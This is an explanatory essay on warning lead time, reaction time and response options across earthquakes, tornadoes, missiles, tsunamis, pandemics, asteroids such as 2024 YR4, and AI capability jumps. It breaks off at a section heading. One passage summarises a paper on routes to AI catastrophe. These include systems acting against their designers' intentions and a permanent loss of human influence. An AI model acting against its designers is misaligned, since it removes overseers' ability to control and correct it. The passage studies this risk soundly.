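# Warning lead time and response options across catastrophic risks: asteroids, pandemics and AI

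## What is warning lead time, and how much does each catastrophe give?

Warning lead time is the interval between the first usable sign of a hazard and the harm it causes. It is seconds for an earthquake, but can be decades for an asteroid whose orbit astronomers have already worked out. Weather services, militaries, seismologists and astronomers all measure it, each by their own rules. They do so because lead time limits how people can respond. A train driver with ten seconds can brake, while a space agency with ten years can try to push an asteroid off course.

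Lead time can depend heavily on how it is measured. On December 13, 2022, a tornado touched down in the Dallas–Fort Worth region and stayed on the ground for 16 minutes. The US National Weather Service issued its warning 7 minutes after touchdown, so the lead time measured to touchdown was zero. But the Weather Service divides a tornado's track into one-minute segments and averages the lead time over all of them, which gives 2.65 minutes for the same warning. Bewley, Brinson and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service*, use this case to show that the agency published the first definition while calculating with the second. The zero is accurate for people where the tornado touched down, but people at the far end of the track had several minutes of warning.

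Two other intervals determine whether a warning is useful. Reaction time is how long a society needs to notice the hazard, learn what it is, choose a response and carry it out. Intervention time is the time left in which a response can still prevent the bad outcome, and it is usually shorter than warning lead time. A household that hears at noon of a flood due at six has six hours of lead time. If the only road out floods at four, its intervention time for leaving is four hours.

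### The urgency ratio

Reaction time and intervention time come together in a formula that Lenton, Rockström and colleagues (2019), in *Climate tipping points*, put forward as part of an argument that the climate is already an emergency:

E = R × U = p × D × τ / T

E is the emergency. R is risk, which insurers define as the probability of the event (p) times the damage it would do (D). U is urgency, the ratio of reaction time (τ, or tau) to the intervention time left (T).

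When the response time τ is shorter than the time left to act, T, people can use the difference, T − τ, for better measurements or debate. When the two are equal (τ/T = 1), the response has to start at once and proceed without setbacks. When τ is longer, even a response that starts immediately will finish too late to work, and, as Lenton and colleagues put it, "we have lost control".

Suppose astronomers give an asteroid a 2 percent chance of hitting a city 20 years from now and killing 500,000 people. A spacecraft to push it aside takes 8 years to build, launch and fly. The push is tiny and takes 4 years to move the asteroid far enough to miss the Earth, so it must happen by year 16. The lead time is 20 years, the intervention time is 16 years and the reaction time is 8 years. The urgency ratio is 8/16, or 0.5. The risk is 0.02 × 500,000, or 10,000 expected deaths, so E is 10,000 × 0.5,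 or 5,000.

If astronomers find the same asteroid 12 years later, p and D stay the same. Lead time is now 8 years, exactly as long as the mission takes, so the spacecraft would arrive on the day of the impact, too late to help. Intervention time is only 4 years, so the ratio is 2 and E rises to 20,000.

Suppose instead that the response is to evacuate the city, which takes a year and works if it is finished by the last day. With 8 years left, its ratio is 1/8. The same asteroid is therefore out of control for one response and comfortably under control for another at the same time. Because the ratio depends on the response as well as the hazard, it makes little sense to ask how urgent an asteroid or a pandemic is without specifying the response.

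The formula also wrongly treats a rise in the ratio from 0.5 to 1 the same as a rise from 1 to 2, because each doubles E. The first rise only uses up slack, but after the second the response comes too late to save the city. And E grows without limit as T shrinks towards zero, even though that response is no longer worth starting by then. The ratio alone, with its threshold at 1, is more useful than the full product for choosing what to do.

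### From seconds to centuries

Earthquake warnings are the shortest that are still useful. Sensors detect a rupture that has already begun, and the alert travels faster than the shaking. *Earthquake Early Warning! New Study Examines Safety Potentials and Limits* (2018), from the US Geological Survey (USGS), gives the example of a rupture that starts in northern California and runs down the San Andreas Fault towards San Francisco. People in the city get up to about 48 seconds of warning if the alert goes out as soon as the system forecasts light shaking there, but only 8 seconds if it goes out when the system forecasts very strong shaking. Small and large earthquakes begin in similar ways, so waiting to be certain of the size uses up the warning time. Either warning gives people time to drop, take cover and hold on, and USGS also lists automatic actions such as slowing trains and closing valves.

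A nuclear attack would give only minutes of warning. According to the Congressional Research Service, long-range missiles from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and sea-based missiles closer to shore might take half that. To retaliate before the attack degrades its weapons and command system, the United States would have to identify and assess the attack, tell the President, decide and launch within that time. Some analysts estimate that the President would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide, which is why war plans are prepared in advance. The President can also wait, since bombers can leave their bases early and submarine missiles might survive the strike.

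Tornado warnings are shorter still on average, though they come with better response options. The National Weather Service aims for an average of 13 minutes but had not reached it since fiscal 2011, in data through 2022. Bewley and colleagues found that the two ways of counting differ by 0.85 minutes, or 12 percent, which implies an average of roughly 7 minutes to touchdown and 8 by the segment method. AccuWeather's *Experts explain how the weather enterprise issues life-saving tornado warnings* (2017) gives an average of 8.7 minutes since 2016. However, for the most violent tornadoes, about 3 percent of the total, the Weather Service has met its 13-minute goal since 2008. Much longer warnings may be coming. *2025 in a Flash* (2026), from NSSL, the federal laboratory for severe storms, reports lead times of up to two hours from a new forecasting system, which the Weather Service began using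 in 2025 only as a demonstration.

Climate tipping points are at the slow end of the scale and fit the definitions badly. A tipping point is a threshold past which part of the climate system shifts to another state and does not easily shift back. Lenton and colleagues argued that the intervention time (T) for preventing such shifts might already be close to zero, while bringing net emissions to zero would take 30 years at best. If T is under 30 years, the ratio of reaction time to intervention time is above 1. They did not conclude that action was pointless. Past their thresholds, ice sheets could take 10,000 years to melt at 1.5°C of warming and less than 1,000 above 2°C, so people may still have considerable influence over how fast the sea rises even if they can no longer prevent tipping.

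No one can put a date on the threshold, either. The best-studied case is the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, the system of currents that carries heat north through the Atlantic. Global Tipping Points' *Earth System Tipping Point Risks* places its threshold at around 2°C of warming but treats the likelihood of a collapse as uncertain. Lohmann (2026), in *Predicting tipping points*, notes that some current climate models show collapses within the next two centuries. Ben-Yami and Boers (2024) extrapolated from past observations and got dates from 2050 to 8065, even assuming the underlying mechanism was right. Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time*. Lohmann adds that researchers can check methods for forecasting earthquakes or market crashes against past ones, but these methods have no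 track record because no one has yet observed a human-caused collapse of this kind.

### Asteroids, pandemics and AI

An asteroid is a rocky or metallic body that orbits the Sun, and it is called a near-Earth object if its path comes close to Earth's. When one hits, its energy of motion turns into blast and heat, and larger asteroids do harm over a wider area. About 1,000 near-Earth objects are more than a kilometer across and could have global effects. The National Academies' *Origins, Worlds, and Life* (2023) reports that astronomers have found roughly 95 percent of them and that none is a current threat. The main concern is mid-sized objects, which could wreck a city or a region, because surveys have catalogued only about 40 percent of them. In Gulf News' *Could Earth be struck without warning?*, NASA's acting planetary defense officer, Kelly Fast, says this gap "keeps me up at night".

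A catalogued asteroid can give decades of warning, but an uncatalogued one may give only hours or none. There was no warning before the 2013 impact over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk, and Astronomy's *An asteroid impact could wipe out a city* describes a small asteroid that fell on Sudan in 2008 after 19 hours' warning. Deflection needs years, though experts differ on how many. Scientists at a 2021 planetary defense conference recommended at least 5 to 10 years of preparation, and Lindley Johnson of NASA told Davis (2018) that he would never want less than 10. Brunswick Group's *Crisis plan*, an undated article from an advisory firm, puts the figure at about 20 years and adds that a few weeks are enough to evacuate people.

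A pandemic pathogen is a virus or other microbe that spreads easily from person to person in many countries, among people with little immunity to it. Unlike an asteroid, whose damage is fixed by its size and course, a pathogen multiplies, so a few dozen unnoticed infections can become millions within months. The first usable sign usually comes after the harm has begun somewhere. Health officials in Wuhan announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia on December 31, 2019. The authorities locked the city down on January 23, and the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic on March 11. The first patients had no warning, the rest of Wuhan had a few weeks, and countries farther away had perhaps ten weeks.

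An AI capability jump is a large, rapid gain in what the most capable AI models of the day, called frontier models, can do. An example would be a model that can break into well-defended computer networks when its predecessors could not. Harm would come from what people do with the system or from what the system does, not from the gain itself. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, distinguish three worst outcomes: human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilization, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, which could happen even while people live in comfort. The routes they consider include systems that act against their designers' intentions, deliberate misuse, careless organizations and competitive pressure to deploy. They give no probabilities and argue that each step from a first failure to a permanent loss needs its own evidence.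 Their argument does not depend on a sudden jump, since steady progress can also outpace safeguards.

Their paper, dated October 2026, contains something close to an urgency ratio for AI, written as an inequality:

τ_AI < τ_response

Here τ_AI is the typical interval between consequential changes in capability reaching deployment, and τ_response is the time needed to assess such a change and put an adequate response in place. The condition can be rewritten as τ_response/τ_AI > 1, a ratio like the one in Lenton and colleagues' formula. Their denominator, T, is the time left before a single bad outcome, whereas τ_AI is the interval between successive changes. If new capabilities arrived every 4 months and each needed a 10-month response, two more would arrive before the response to the first was in place. A single team handling them one at a time would fall further behind each year, while several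 teams working in parallel would stay 10 months behind.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that neither situation is a catastrophe in itself. Existing restrictions may already cover a new capability, and a developer can postpone deployment until better controls are ready, which astronomers cannot do with an asteroid.

| Hazard | Typical warning | Main response that fits | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake shaking | Seconds (8 to 48 in the San Francisco example) | Drop, cover and hold on; slow trains | USGS |
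| Missile attack | About 30 minutes, perhaps 15 from the sea | Choose a prepared plan, or wait | Congressional Research Service |
| Tornado | About 7 to 9 minutes on average | Take shelter | Bewley and colleagues; AccuWeather |
| New pandemic | Days to weeks, longer far from the source | Isolate cases, reduce contact, develop vaccines | COVID-19 dates given above |
| Undiscovered small asteroid | None to weeks (19 hours in 2008) | Move people away | Astronomy; Brunswick Group |
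| Catalogued asteroid | Years to decades | Deflect it | Davis; Astronomy |
| Climate tipping | Decades, with no reliable date | Cut emissions; adapt | Lenton and colleagues; Ben-Yami and Boers |
| AI capability jump | Disputed | Test, restrict, delay deployment | Sienicki and Sienicki |

The table suggests that lead time, more than the nature of the hazard, determines which responses people can still carry out. Much of the table fits this claim, but some rows fit less well. A missile gives about four times the notice of a tornado, yet a family with a cellar can do more about the tornado than a President can about the warheads. Climate change has given decades of notice and may still have a ratio above 1. The claim therefore has to account for reaction time as well, and it cannot be applied to AI until someone can say how much warning there is.

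## Where does the time between first signal and harm go?

Reaction time has four phases: detection (noticing the hazard), characterization (learning what it is and what it will do), decision and implementation. Detection ends when a report reaches someone who can recognize the hazard, so an unexamined photograph of an asteroid does not count. Characterization ends when people know enough to choose between responses, usually well before they know everything. Decision ends when someone with authority commits money, people or orders. Implementation ends when the response has taken effect, so it is still under way while a spacecraft is traveling to deflect an asteroid.

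Detection has to come first, but the other phases can overlap. Suppose engineers need a year to measure an asteroid and five years to build and fly a spacecraft. If they do these one after the other, the work takes six years. If they start building on the first day and leave the final design choices until the measurements arrive, it takes about five. But if the asteroid turns out to be harmless, they will have partly built a spacecraft that nobody needs.

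Time lost early is hard to recover. The date of the harm does not move, so every lost month leaves a month less for the later phases, and implementation often has a minimum length that more money cannot reduce much. The hazard also changes while people wait. For example, an asteroid flying away from Earth grows fainter, so a measurement that a small telescope could make this week may need one of the world's largest next month and be impossible the month after.

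### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Both problems arose with 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters across. ATLAS, a survey that searches the sky for asteroids, photographed it from Chile on December 27, 2024, two days after its closest approach to Earth. It had come from the direction of the daytime sky. The survey reported it within about three hours (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). The Minor Planet Center, the world's clearing house for asteroid positions, announced it 12 hours after the first image. Monitoring systems soon found a chance of about 0.05 percent that it would hit Earth on December 22, 2032.

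Astronomers lost some of their best opportunities to observe 2024 YR4 in the following week. Borzych (2025) interviewed 36 specialists for a NASA review, *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4*. Radar can measure an asteroid's distance very precisely, but only while it is close. The Goldstone radar in California could have reached 2024 YR4 until about December 29. NASA did not confirm the asteroid's unusual hazard rating until December 29 or 30, and Goldstone's three operators were away for the holidays. An infrared telescope in Hawaii could have observed the asteroid until January 2. Astronomer Cristina Thomas was using it that night, but she did not know about the rating and kept to brighter targets because of a fault with her remote connection.

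The giant Arecibo radar in Puerto Rico might have settled the matter, but it collapsed in 2020. Borzych's interviewees said it could have achieved by January 2 the precision that other telescopes didn't reach until May 2025.

An automatic alert would have added little work, since asteroids then reached this rating only two or three times a year. It would probably have saved the infrared observation, but probably not the radar one, because the asteroid reached the rating just as the radar's window closed. Alerting the operators earlier would have meant many alerts about asteroids that soon turned out to be harmless. NASA has since tested automatic alerts on another asteroid.

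The impact probability rose through January because new measurements narrowed the range of possible orbits while Earth stayed inside it, taking up a larger share. Usually Earth drops out of the range and the probability falls. By January 27 three separate monitoring centers put the chance above 1 percent, the agreed threshold for a warning. On January 29 the International Asteroid Warning Network, a UN-endorsed group of observatories and space agencies, issued its first formal notification outside an exercise.

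That was 33 days after discovery, and the asteroid was already too faint for small telescopes to be much use. A full moon then stopped observations from February 9 to 15. When astronomers could look again, the asteroid had faded to magnitude 24, about a thousand times fainter than when ATLAS found it. The probability of impact peaked at 3.1 percent on February 18. Measurements from some of the world's largest telescopes then lowered it quickly, and by February 23 they had ruled out an Earth impact in 2032.

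The decision phase had barely begun by February 5, when the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group, in which space agencies discuss how to respond to such threats, judged it too early to recommend a mission. The group planned to look again in late April or early May, when the asteroid would disappear from view. Borzych reports that members expected to lose little time by waiting. This proved correct only because telescope observations settled the question before the asteroid faded.

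A smaller asteroid might not have allowed that. *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (De Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026) modeled a 10-meter version of the asteroid on the same orbit. It would have become too faint for ground telescopes at the start of February, while its chance of hitting Earth was still above 1 percent.

The Moon stayed in the range of possible paths as Earth dropped out of it, and the chance of a lunar impact on the same date in 2032 reached about 4 percent by the spring of 2025. Ground telescopes could not see the asteroid again until 2028, but the James Webb Space Telescope took images of it on February 18 and 26, 2026. They showed that the asteroid would miss the Moon by about 22,900 kilometers, give or take 800. De Wit and colleagues also used the data to rule out any Earth impact over the next century, including a slight remaining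 chance in 2047.

Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, searched old survey images and found faint streaks from 2016 that fit the asteroid's path. The orbit they calculated passes 22,001 kilometers from the Moon, which agrees with the Webb figure to within about one standard error. If the streaks are genuine, the measurement that would have settled whether the asteroid would hit the Moon had been in an archive for eight years before anyone knew the asteroid existed.

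### What could have been launched

For most of 2025, nobody knew whether asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Moon. Debris from an impact could have raised the flow of tiny meteoroids in low Earth orbit to as much as 1,000 times its normal level for a few days, endangering astronauts and satellites. In the NASA-led study *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4*, Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues (2025) worked out what space agencies could have done about the asteroid.

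An earlier study, *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025), found many launch windows, including some suitable for a deflection mission. A launch window means that a rocket can reach the asteroid, but engineers also have to build the right spacecraft in time. To do that, they need to know what kind of object it will hit.

Barbee and colleagues found that the best reconnaissance missions to the asteroid 2024 YR4 would launch in late 2028, about three years after they wrote. In slides for a 2024 exercise, NASA called a three-year development schedule aggressive. Even a spacecraft that was ready when ATLAS found the asteroid could not have launched until December 2025 or arrived until early 2027, because of the asteroid's orbit and the power of existing rockets.

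Deflection means changing the asteroid's speed slightly so that it arrives too early or too late to hit. The change must be large enough to make the asteroid miss, but Barbee and colleagues also wanted to keep it below a tenth of the asteroid's escape velocity, the speed material needs to leave its surface for good. A harder push might break the asteroid into large pieces on paths that are hard to predict.

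The asteroid's mass was uncertain, with a plausible range of about 51,000 to 711,000 tonnes. An impact changes an asteroid's speed by roughly twice the spacecraft's momentum divided by the asteroid's mass, so the same spacecraft would change its speed 14 times as much at the lowest mass as at the highest. At the highest mass, a 72-kilogram impactor arriving at 9.9 kilometers per second would be enough for most of the possible impact points on the Moon. It would change the asteroid's speed by 0.2 centimeters per second, under the limit of 0.5 for that mass. At the lowest mass, the same impactor would change the speed by 2.8 centimeters per second, about 15 times the limit of 0.18. An impactor small enough to stay within that limit would weigh about 2 kilograms, and would have almost no effect on an asteroid of the highest mass.

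A scouting mission could have narrowed the range. According to NASA's exercise slides, a flyby typically leaves an asteroid's mass uncertain by about 50 percent, while a rendezvous, in which the spacecraft stays alongside the asteroid, reduces the uncertainty to below 1 percent. But an efficient impactor had to launch by July 2028 to strike near the asteroid's closest point to the Sun that November. A scout launched in December 2028 would have arrived in June 2029, too late to inform that mission.

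Barbee and colleagues concluded that deflection was impractical, partly because the asteroid's mass was poorly known and partly because they thought it would be quite challenging to have an impactor ready by mid-2028, even if work began at once. If they had known the mass, the schedule would have been tight but perhaps possible.

Disruption, which means shattering the asteroid into pieces no more than 10 meters across and scattering them widely, could tolerate more uncertainty about the asteroid's mass. The blow has to exceed a minimum but has no maximum, so engineers can design for the heaviest mass the asteroid might have, and the spacecraft will also work if it is lighter. The most capable impactor that Barbee and colleagues studied could shatter an asteroid up to 81 meters wide, while the plausible range for 2024 YR4 ended at about 75 meters. Not knowing the mass would have required a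 bigger spacecraft but would not have ruled out the mission.

| Mission to 2024 YR4 | Launch | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Best in late 2028 | About three years to build it |
| Deflection by impactor | By July 2028 | Mass unknown, and no time to scout |
| Deflection by nuclear device | Late 2028 | Such spacecraft usually take at least five years to build |
| Disruption by impactor | April 2030 to April 2032 | Must hit at high speed and leave time for debris to spread |
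| Disruption by nuclear device | Late 2029 to late 2031 | Must detonate within milliseconds of the right moment |

One campaign that Barbee and colleagues proposed deliberately overlapped the phases. Engineers would start building a scout and a disruption spacecraft in late 2025, before anyone knew whether the asteroid would hit the Moon. The scout would report in June 2029, leaving most of a year to adjust the other spacecraft before its launch in April 2030. That spacecraft would strike the asteroid in August 2032, four months before the impact date. Waiting for certainty in mid-2028 would have ruled out some of the missions, so the researchers suggested development plans with points where agencies could stop work or repurpose the spacecraft. The Webb images made the missions unnecessary about five months after the study appeared in September 2025.

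### The 7-1-7 target for outbreaks

Public health officials time their work on outbreaks against a target called 7-1-7. Under this target, a health system should detect an outbreak within 7 days of its emergence, notify public health authorities within 1 day of detection, and complete a set of early response actions within 7 days of notification. By August 2026, about half the world's countries had adopted the target or were moving toward it, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026).

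The first 8 days of the target count as detection, because nobody with the power to act knows about the outbreak until notification. The last 7 days cover characterization, decision and the start of implementation. Meeting the target therefore means only that the response began in time, and the outbreak may still go on for months.

Officials measure time from an outbreak's emergence, a date they work out afterwards. *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a case study from Uganda, defines emergence as the day the first known patient fell ill if the disease is new to the area, or the day cases rose above their usual level by a preset amount if the disease is always present.

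The largest of the recent studies, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*, covered 1,435 events in Thailand between January 2024 and June 2025. Health workers detected 85 percent of them on time, notified the authorities on time in 73 percent and responded on time in 83 percent, but only 50 percent met all three targets. That is close to the 52 percent expected if delays in the three phases were independent (0.85 × 0.73 × 0.83). A system can therefore perform fairly well in every phase and still miss at least one target in half of all events.

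Different outbreaks also stall at different points. For diseases that Thailand classes as dangerous, officials detected only 71 percent of outbreaks on time, but reported 95 percent and responded to 99 percent on time. People knew what to do once they recognized such a disease, but they often recognized it late. None of the outbreaks in hotels, about 3 percent of the total, met the full target.

*Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* examined 134 events in Liberia, where response was the slowest stage. Officials reported at least one bottleneck in detection for 57 percent of events, in notification for 15 percent and in early response for 82 percent. One frequent detection problem was that health workers did not suspect the disease a patient had.

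An earlier study of five countries, *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, found the longest delays in notification and response where several bodies had to work together, as when an animal disease reaches people. It also found that countries missed the detection target for a third of COVID-19 and influenza A events, even though they expected these threats. Countries do particularly badly with vaccine-preventable diseases, meeting the response target in only 39 percent of outbreaks, according to 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* (2026). The 7-1-7 Alliance recommends keeping emergency money where local officials can spend it immediately, because a local team may identify a threat but be unable to pay for the response. It also cites laboratory delays as a cause.

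These figures probably overstate the health systems' speed. They include only outbreaks that someone eventually noticed, and records are often incomplete. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics for effective detection* included only 58 of 134 events in Cambodia because the others lacked the necessary dates.

### Three hours to clear a coast

Tsunami alert levels are set by working backwards from how long the response takes. Under 2014 criteria for the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center and the national centers it advises, a threatened coast goes under a warning, meaning evacuate, when the first wave is less than three hours away. At three to six hours it goes under a watch, meaning prepare to evacuate. Beyond six hours, officials only monitor. The three-hour threshold came from Hawaii's emergency managers, who needed that long to evacuate all of the state's coasts safely.

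At this line, the urgency ratio for evacuation is 1, because a three-hour evacuation that starts three hours before the wave arrives only just finishes in time. The guidance calls the three-hour figure conservative and tells each country to consider its own situation. A village with a hill behind the beach, for example, needs much less time to evacuate.

Near the earthquake, there is too little time to finish characterizing the threat before deciding whether to evacuate. The Center typically sends its first message within 10 minutes, but forecasting wave heights takes 30 minutes to an hour, and the first wave often reaches nearby coasts within an hour. The criteria therefore call for evacuating those coasts based only on the earthquake's size, depth and location.

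## What can be done about an asteroid with hours, years or decades of notice?

With hours or days of notice, people in an asteroid's path can leave or take cover. With years of notice, space agencies can also try to push the asteroid off course. How hard they have to push depends on its mass and how long before the impact date they do it.

### Why an early push can be small

The most efficient push is along the asteroid's direction of travel or straight against it. This changes how long the asteroid takes to orbit the Sun, and so when it reaches the point where its path crosses Earth's. Earth moves at about 30 kilometers per second, so it travels 15,000 kilometers, a little more than its own diameter, in about eight minutes. An asteroid that arrives eight minutes early or late will usually miss.

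Suppose a spacecraft speeds up an asteroid on a circular orbit by one part in a million. The orbit becomes wider by two parts in a million. An orbit's period grows as its size to the power of 3/2, so the period becomes longer by three parts in a million, and the asteroid falls behind its old schedule by three millionths of whatever time passes. (Pushing it forward makes it late.) Multiplying the delay by the asteroid's speed gives a rule of thumb:

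displacement ≈ 3 × Δv × t

Here Δv is the change in speed and t is the time left until the impact date. For a miss of 15,000 kilometers, the rule gives:

| Time left | Speed change needed |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 16 cm per second |
| 10 years | 1.6 cm per second |
| 30 years | 0.5 cm per second |

Even the largest of these is only about a ninth of walking pace, but an asteroid 100 meters wide weighs around a million tons.

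The rule is approximate. The National Research Council's *Defending Planet Earth* (2010), a report by a committee of US experts, estimates that a change of 1 centimeter per second shifts an asteroid by 15,000 kilometers after ten years. The rule gives about 9,500 kilometers, but the committee offered its figure only as an order of magnitude. The rule is least reliable with one year left, because the delay builds up over complete orbits and the asteroid may not finish one.

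*The Effect of Warning Time on the Deflection of Earth-Impacting Asteroids* (Greenstreet, 2019) describes a simulation of 10,000 asteroids on course to hit Earth. The push needed to deflect them grew as the warning time shrank, though ten years could still be enough. A minority needed a push up to 20 times smaller than most, because they would pass close to a planet before the impact and its gravity would magnify any small change in their path. That magnification also makes it hard to predict whether such an asteroid will hit Earth.

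Apophis, an asteroid about 325 meters wide, is an extreme example of how early action can make deflection easier. In 2006 it seemed to have a small chance of hitting Earth in 2036, after a close pass in 2029. *Threat Mitigation*, a paper from that period, estimated that deflecting it after the close pass would require changing its velocity by about 5 centimeters per second, while a change 100,000 times smaller, as little as half a micrometer per second, would be enough before 2020. The early push would only have had to steer Apophis around a keyhole, a small region near Earth where gravity bends an asteroid's path just enough to cause a later impact. Astronomers have since concluded that Apophis needs no deflection.

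These figures are for a single sudden push. If a spacecraft instead pushes gently for years, the displacement grows with the square of the time, as *Directed Energy Missions for Planetary Defense* (2016) explains. Halving the time therefore cuts the displacement to a quarter, compared with half for an impact.

### Four responses

The National Research Council's committee compared four responses: civil defense, slow pushes, kinetic impact and nuclear detonation. It counted warning time from the decision to prevent the impact, so ten years' warning in its figures excludes the time governments take to decide.

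Civil defense means warning people, sheltering them and moving them away. The committee considered it the main response for objects from tens of meters to perhaps 100 meters wide, and for objects of any size when there is very little warning. Most objects in that size range explode in the air, as one did over Siberia in 1908, and the blast and heat can cause destruction over thousands of square kilometers. If astronomers spot an object 1 to 10 meters wide hours or days before impact, people near the impact point should stay indoors and away from windows. If the object is 10 to 25 meters wide and there are days to weeks of notice, officials should evacuate a zone a few tens of kilometers wide, much as they would for a flood or volcanic eruption.

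Civil defense is harder against larger objects. If an asteroid hundreds of meters wide were due in anywhere from days to a few years, emergency managers would have to plan as they would for the worst earthquakes on record. The committee thought the usual preparations would be irrelevant against an object that could destroy civilization and would arrive within a few years. It still wanted every plan to include civil defense in case a deflection failed.

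The committee considered the gravity tractor the closest to ready of the slow-push methods. A heavy spacecraft hovers beside the asteroid for years and pulls it along by gravity, firing its engines at an angle so that the exhaust misses the surface. The asteroid's acceleration depends on the spacecraft's mass and distance. Because a tractor can hover ten times closer to a 100-meter asteroid than to a 1-kilometer one, it accelerates the smaller asteroid 100 times as much.

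With about 40 years of warning, engineers could spend almost ten years building the tractor and flying it to the asteroid, ten years pulling, and the remaining two decades monitoring the asteroid as its displacement grew. This schedule works for asteroids up to about 100 meters wide. Sending replacement tractors and pulling for 30 years would raise that limit by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The method is precise and hardly depends on the asteroid's composition, but evacuation alone might be enough for asteroids of this size. The committee thought the method could also be useful for larger asteroids heading for a keyhole, probably fewer than 10 percent of cases, and for fine adjustments after a harder push.

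Kinetic impact is much quicker. A spacecraft of mass m hits an asteroid of mass M at relative speed U, and changes its speed by

Δv = β × m × U / M

The factor β (beta) is the momentum multiplier. If the asteroid absorbs the spacecraft, β is 1. Usually the crash throws rock back the way the spacecraft came, and the recoil adds to the push. In 2010 the committee thought β would usually lie between 1 and 10, depending mostly on how porous the asteroid was. Both β and the approach speed greatly affect how large an asteroid a spacecraft can deflect. With β at 1 and an approach speed of 5 kilometers per second, a 10-ton spacecraft could change the velocity of a porous asteroid 180 meters wide by 1 centimeter per second. With β at 10 and an approach speed of 50 kilometers per second, it could do the same to an asteroid 700 meters wide.

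The committee estimated that, with 40 years of warning, about ten 10-ton impactors striking 30 years before the impact date could divert an asteroid about 750 meters wide. With 10 years of warning and a crash program to launch ten spacecraft within 4 or 5 years, the limit might be about 500 meters. With 1 to 2 years of warning, a single impactor launched within six months of discovery might move a 100-meter asteroid.

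The last estimate now looks doubtful because such a hard blow could break the asteroid apart, a danger the committee left for further study. An asteroid 100 meters wide and twice as dense as water has an escape velocity of about 5 centimeters per second. With a year left, the rule of thumb calls for a push of 16 centimeters per second, about three times the escape velocity. In *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios*, Cano, Barbee and colleagues (2025) used the common limit of a tenth of escape velocity for a safe deflection, and assumed an asteroid would shatter thoroughly only above ten times escape velocity. The committee's impactor would give a push between those two limits, where large pieces might stay on course for Earth. A push within the safe limit, about 0.5 centimeters per second, would need roughly 30 years to make the asteroid miss. Several small impacts,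 spaced out over time, can provide the same total push as a larger one.

A nuclear device delivers far more energy for its weight. In the committee's preferred version, it explodes near the asteroid. Neutrons heat a thin layer of rock on the near side, the layer flies off, and the recoil pushes the asteroid the other way. A simulated blast about 150 meters above a 1-kilometer asteroid changed its speed by 2.2 to 2.4 centimeters per second and left about 97.5 percent of it in one piece. The change might be only 0.8 centimeters per second for a very porous asteroid, because porous rock absorbs the shock.

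By the rule of thumb, a push of 2 centimeters per second shifts an asteroid's position by about 19,000 kilometers over ten years. The committee found that nuclear explosions are the only practical way to move asteroids wider than about a kilometer, short of sending 100 or more heavy impactors. It also found that they may be the only way to stop one wider than 500 meters with less than a decade's warning. An asteroid wider than about 10 kilometers might need a bigger explosion than anyone has tested.

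### What DART measured and what Hera is finding

Kinetic impact is the only deflection method NASA has tried on a real asteroid. On September 26, 2022, its 570-kilogram DART spacecraft hit Dimorphos at about 6 kilometers per second. Dimorphos is about 151 meters wide and orbits the 730-meter asteroid Didymos. Neither threatened Earth. NASA chose a pair because a small change is much easier to see in a tight orbit of a few hours than in an orbit around the Sun.

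The impact slowed Dimorphos, which dropped closer to Didymos and now orbits it in less time. *The ESA Hera Mission* (Michel, Küppers and colleagues, 2026) reports that the orbital period shortened by 33 minutes from 11 hours and 55 minutes, or 4.6 percent. Dividing by three, as in the rule of thumb, gives a change in speed of about 1.5 percent.

The momentum multiplier, β, was harder to determine. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) concludes that the escaping debris gave Dimorphos significantly more momentum than the spacecraft did, which puts β above 2. But calculating β requires the asteroid's mass, and DART did not measure its density, so the calculation relies on an assumed value. *DART ejecta reveal the recoil momentum budget of a kinetic impact* (2026) instead works out the momentum of the debris first and then derives the mass from it. With a β above 2, one spacecraft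 could do the work of two or more. A higher β would also bring the asteroid closer to breaking apart, so planners have to guard against β being too high as well as too low.

NASA reported in March 2026 that the impact had also changed the pair's 770-day orbit around the Sun by a fraction of a second, the first time a human-made object had measurably altered such an orbit. According to Particle.news' *Study Confirms DART Nudged Asteroid Pair’s Solar Orbit, a First for Humanity*, the change was about 0.15 seconds per orbit, which would add up to 0.7 seconds in ten years. Making an asteroid miss Earth by 15,000 kilometers requires a shift of about 500 seconds. A lone asteroid the size of Dimorphos would have moved much farther, because DART also had to move Didymos, which has more than 100 times the volume of Dimorphos.

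The European Space Agency (ESA) launched the Hera spacecraft in October 2024 to inspect the damage DART did to Dimorphos, and it reached Dimorphos and Didymos in November 2026. Its first images show that DART flattened one face of Dimorphos into a crater as wide as the asteroid. Dimorphos used to keep the same side towards Didymos but now tumbles. BBC Sky at Night Magazine's *A crater as big as a stadium has been spotted* (2026) describes a swarm of boulders a few meters across around it. Greenwood's *First Images Reveal Results of NASA’s Asteroid-Smashing Mission* (2026) reports that Hera will move closer in December and release two small satellites in January 2027, partly to study the interior of Dimorphos.

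Hera arrived more than four years after the impact. In a real emergency that would be too slow, because engineers would need to know what the first impactor had done before sending the next one. Cano and colleagues therefore wanted a spacecraft waiting beside the asteroid and enough time between impacts for the debris to clear. The boulders around Dimorphos suggest that clearing may take years, although a lone asteroid has weaker gravity than Dimorphos and its companion together and may lose its debris sooner.

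### An exercise with 14 years of notice

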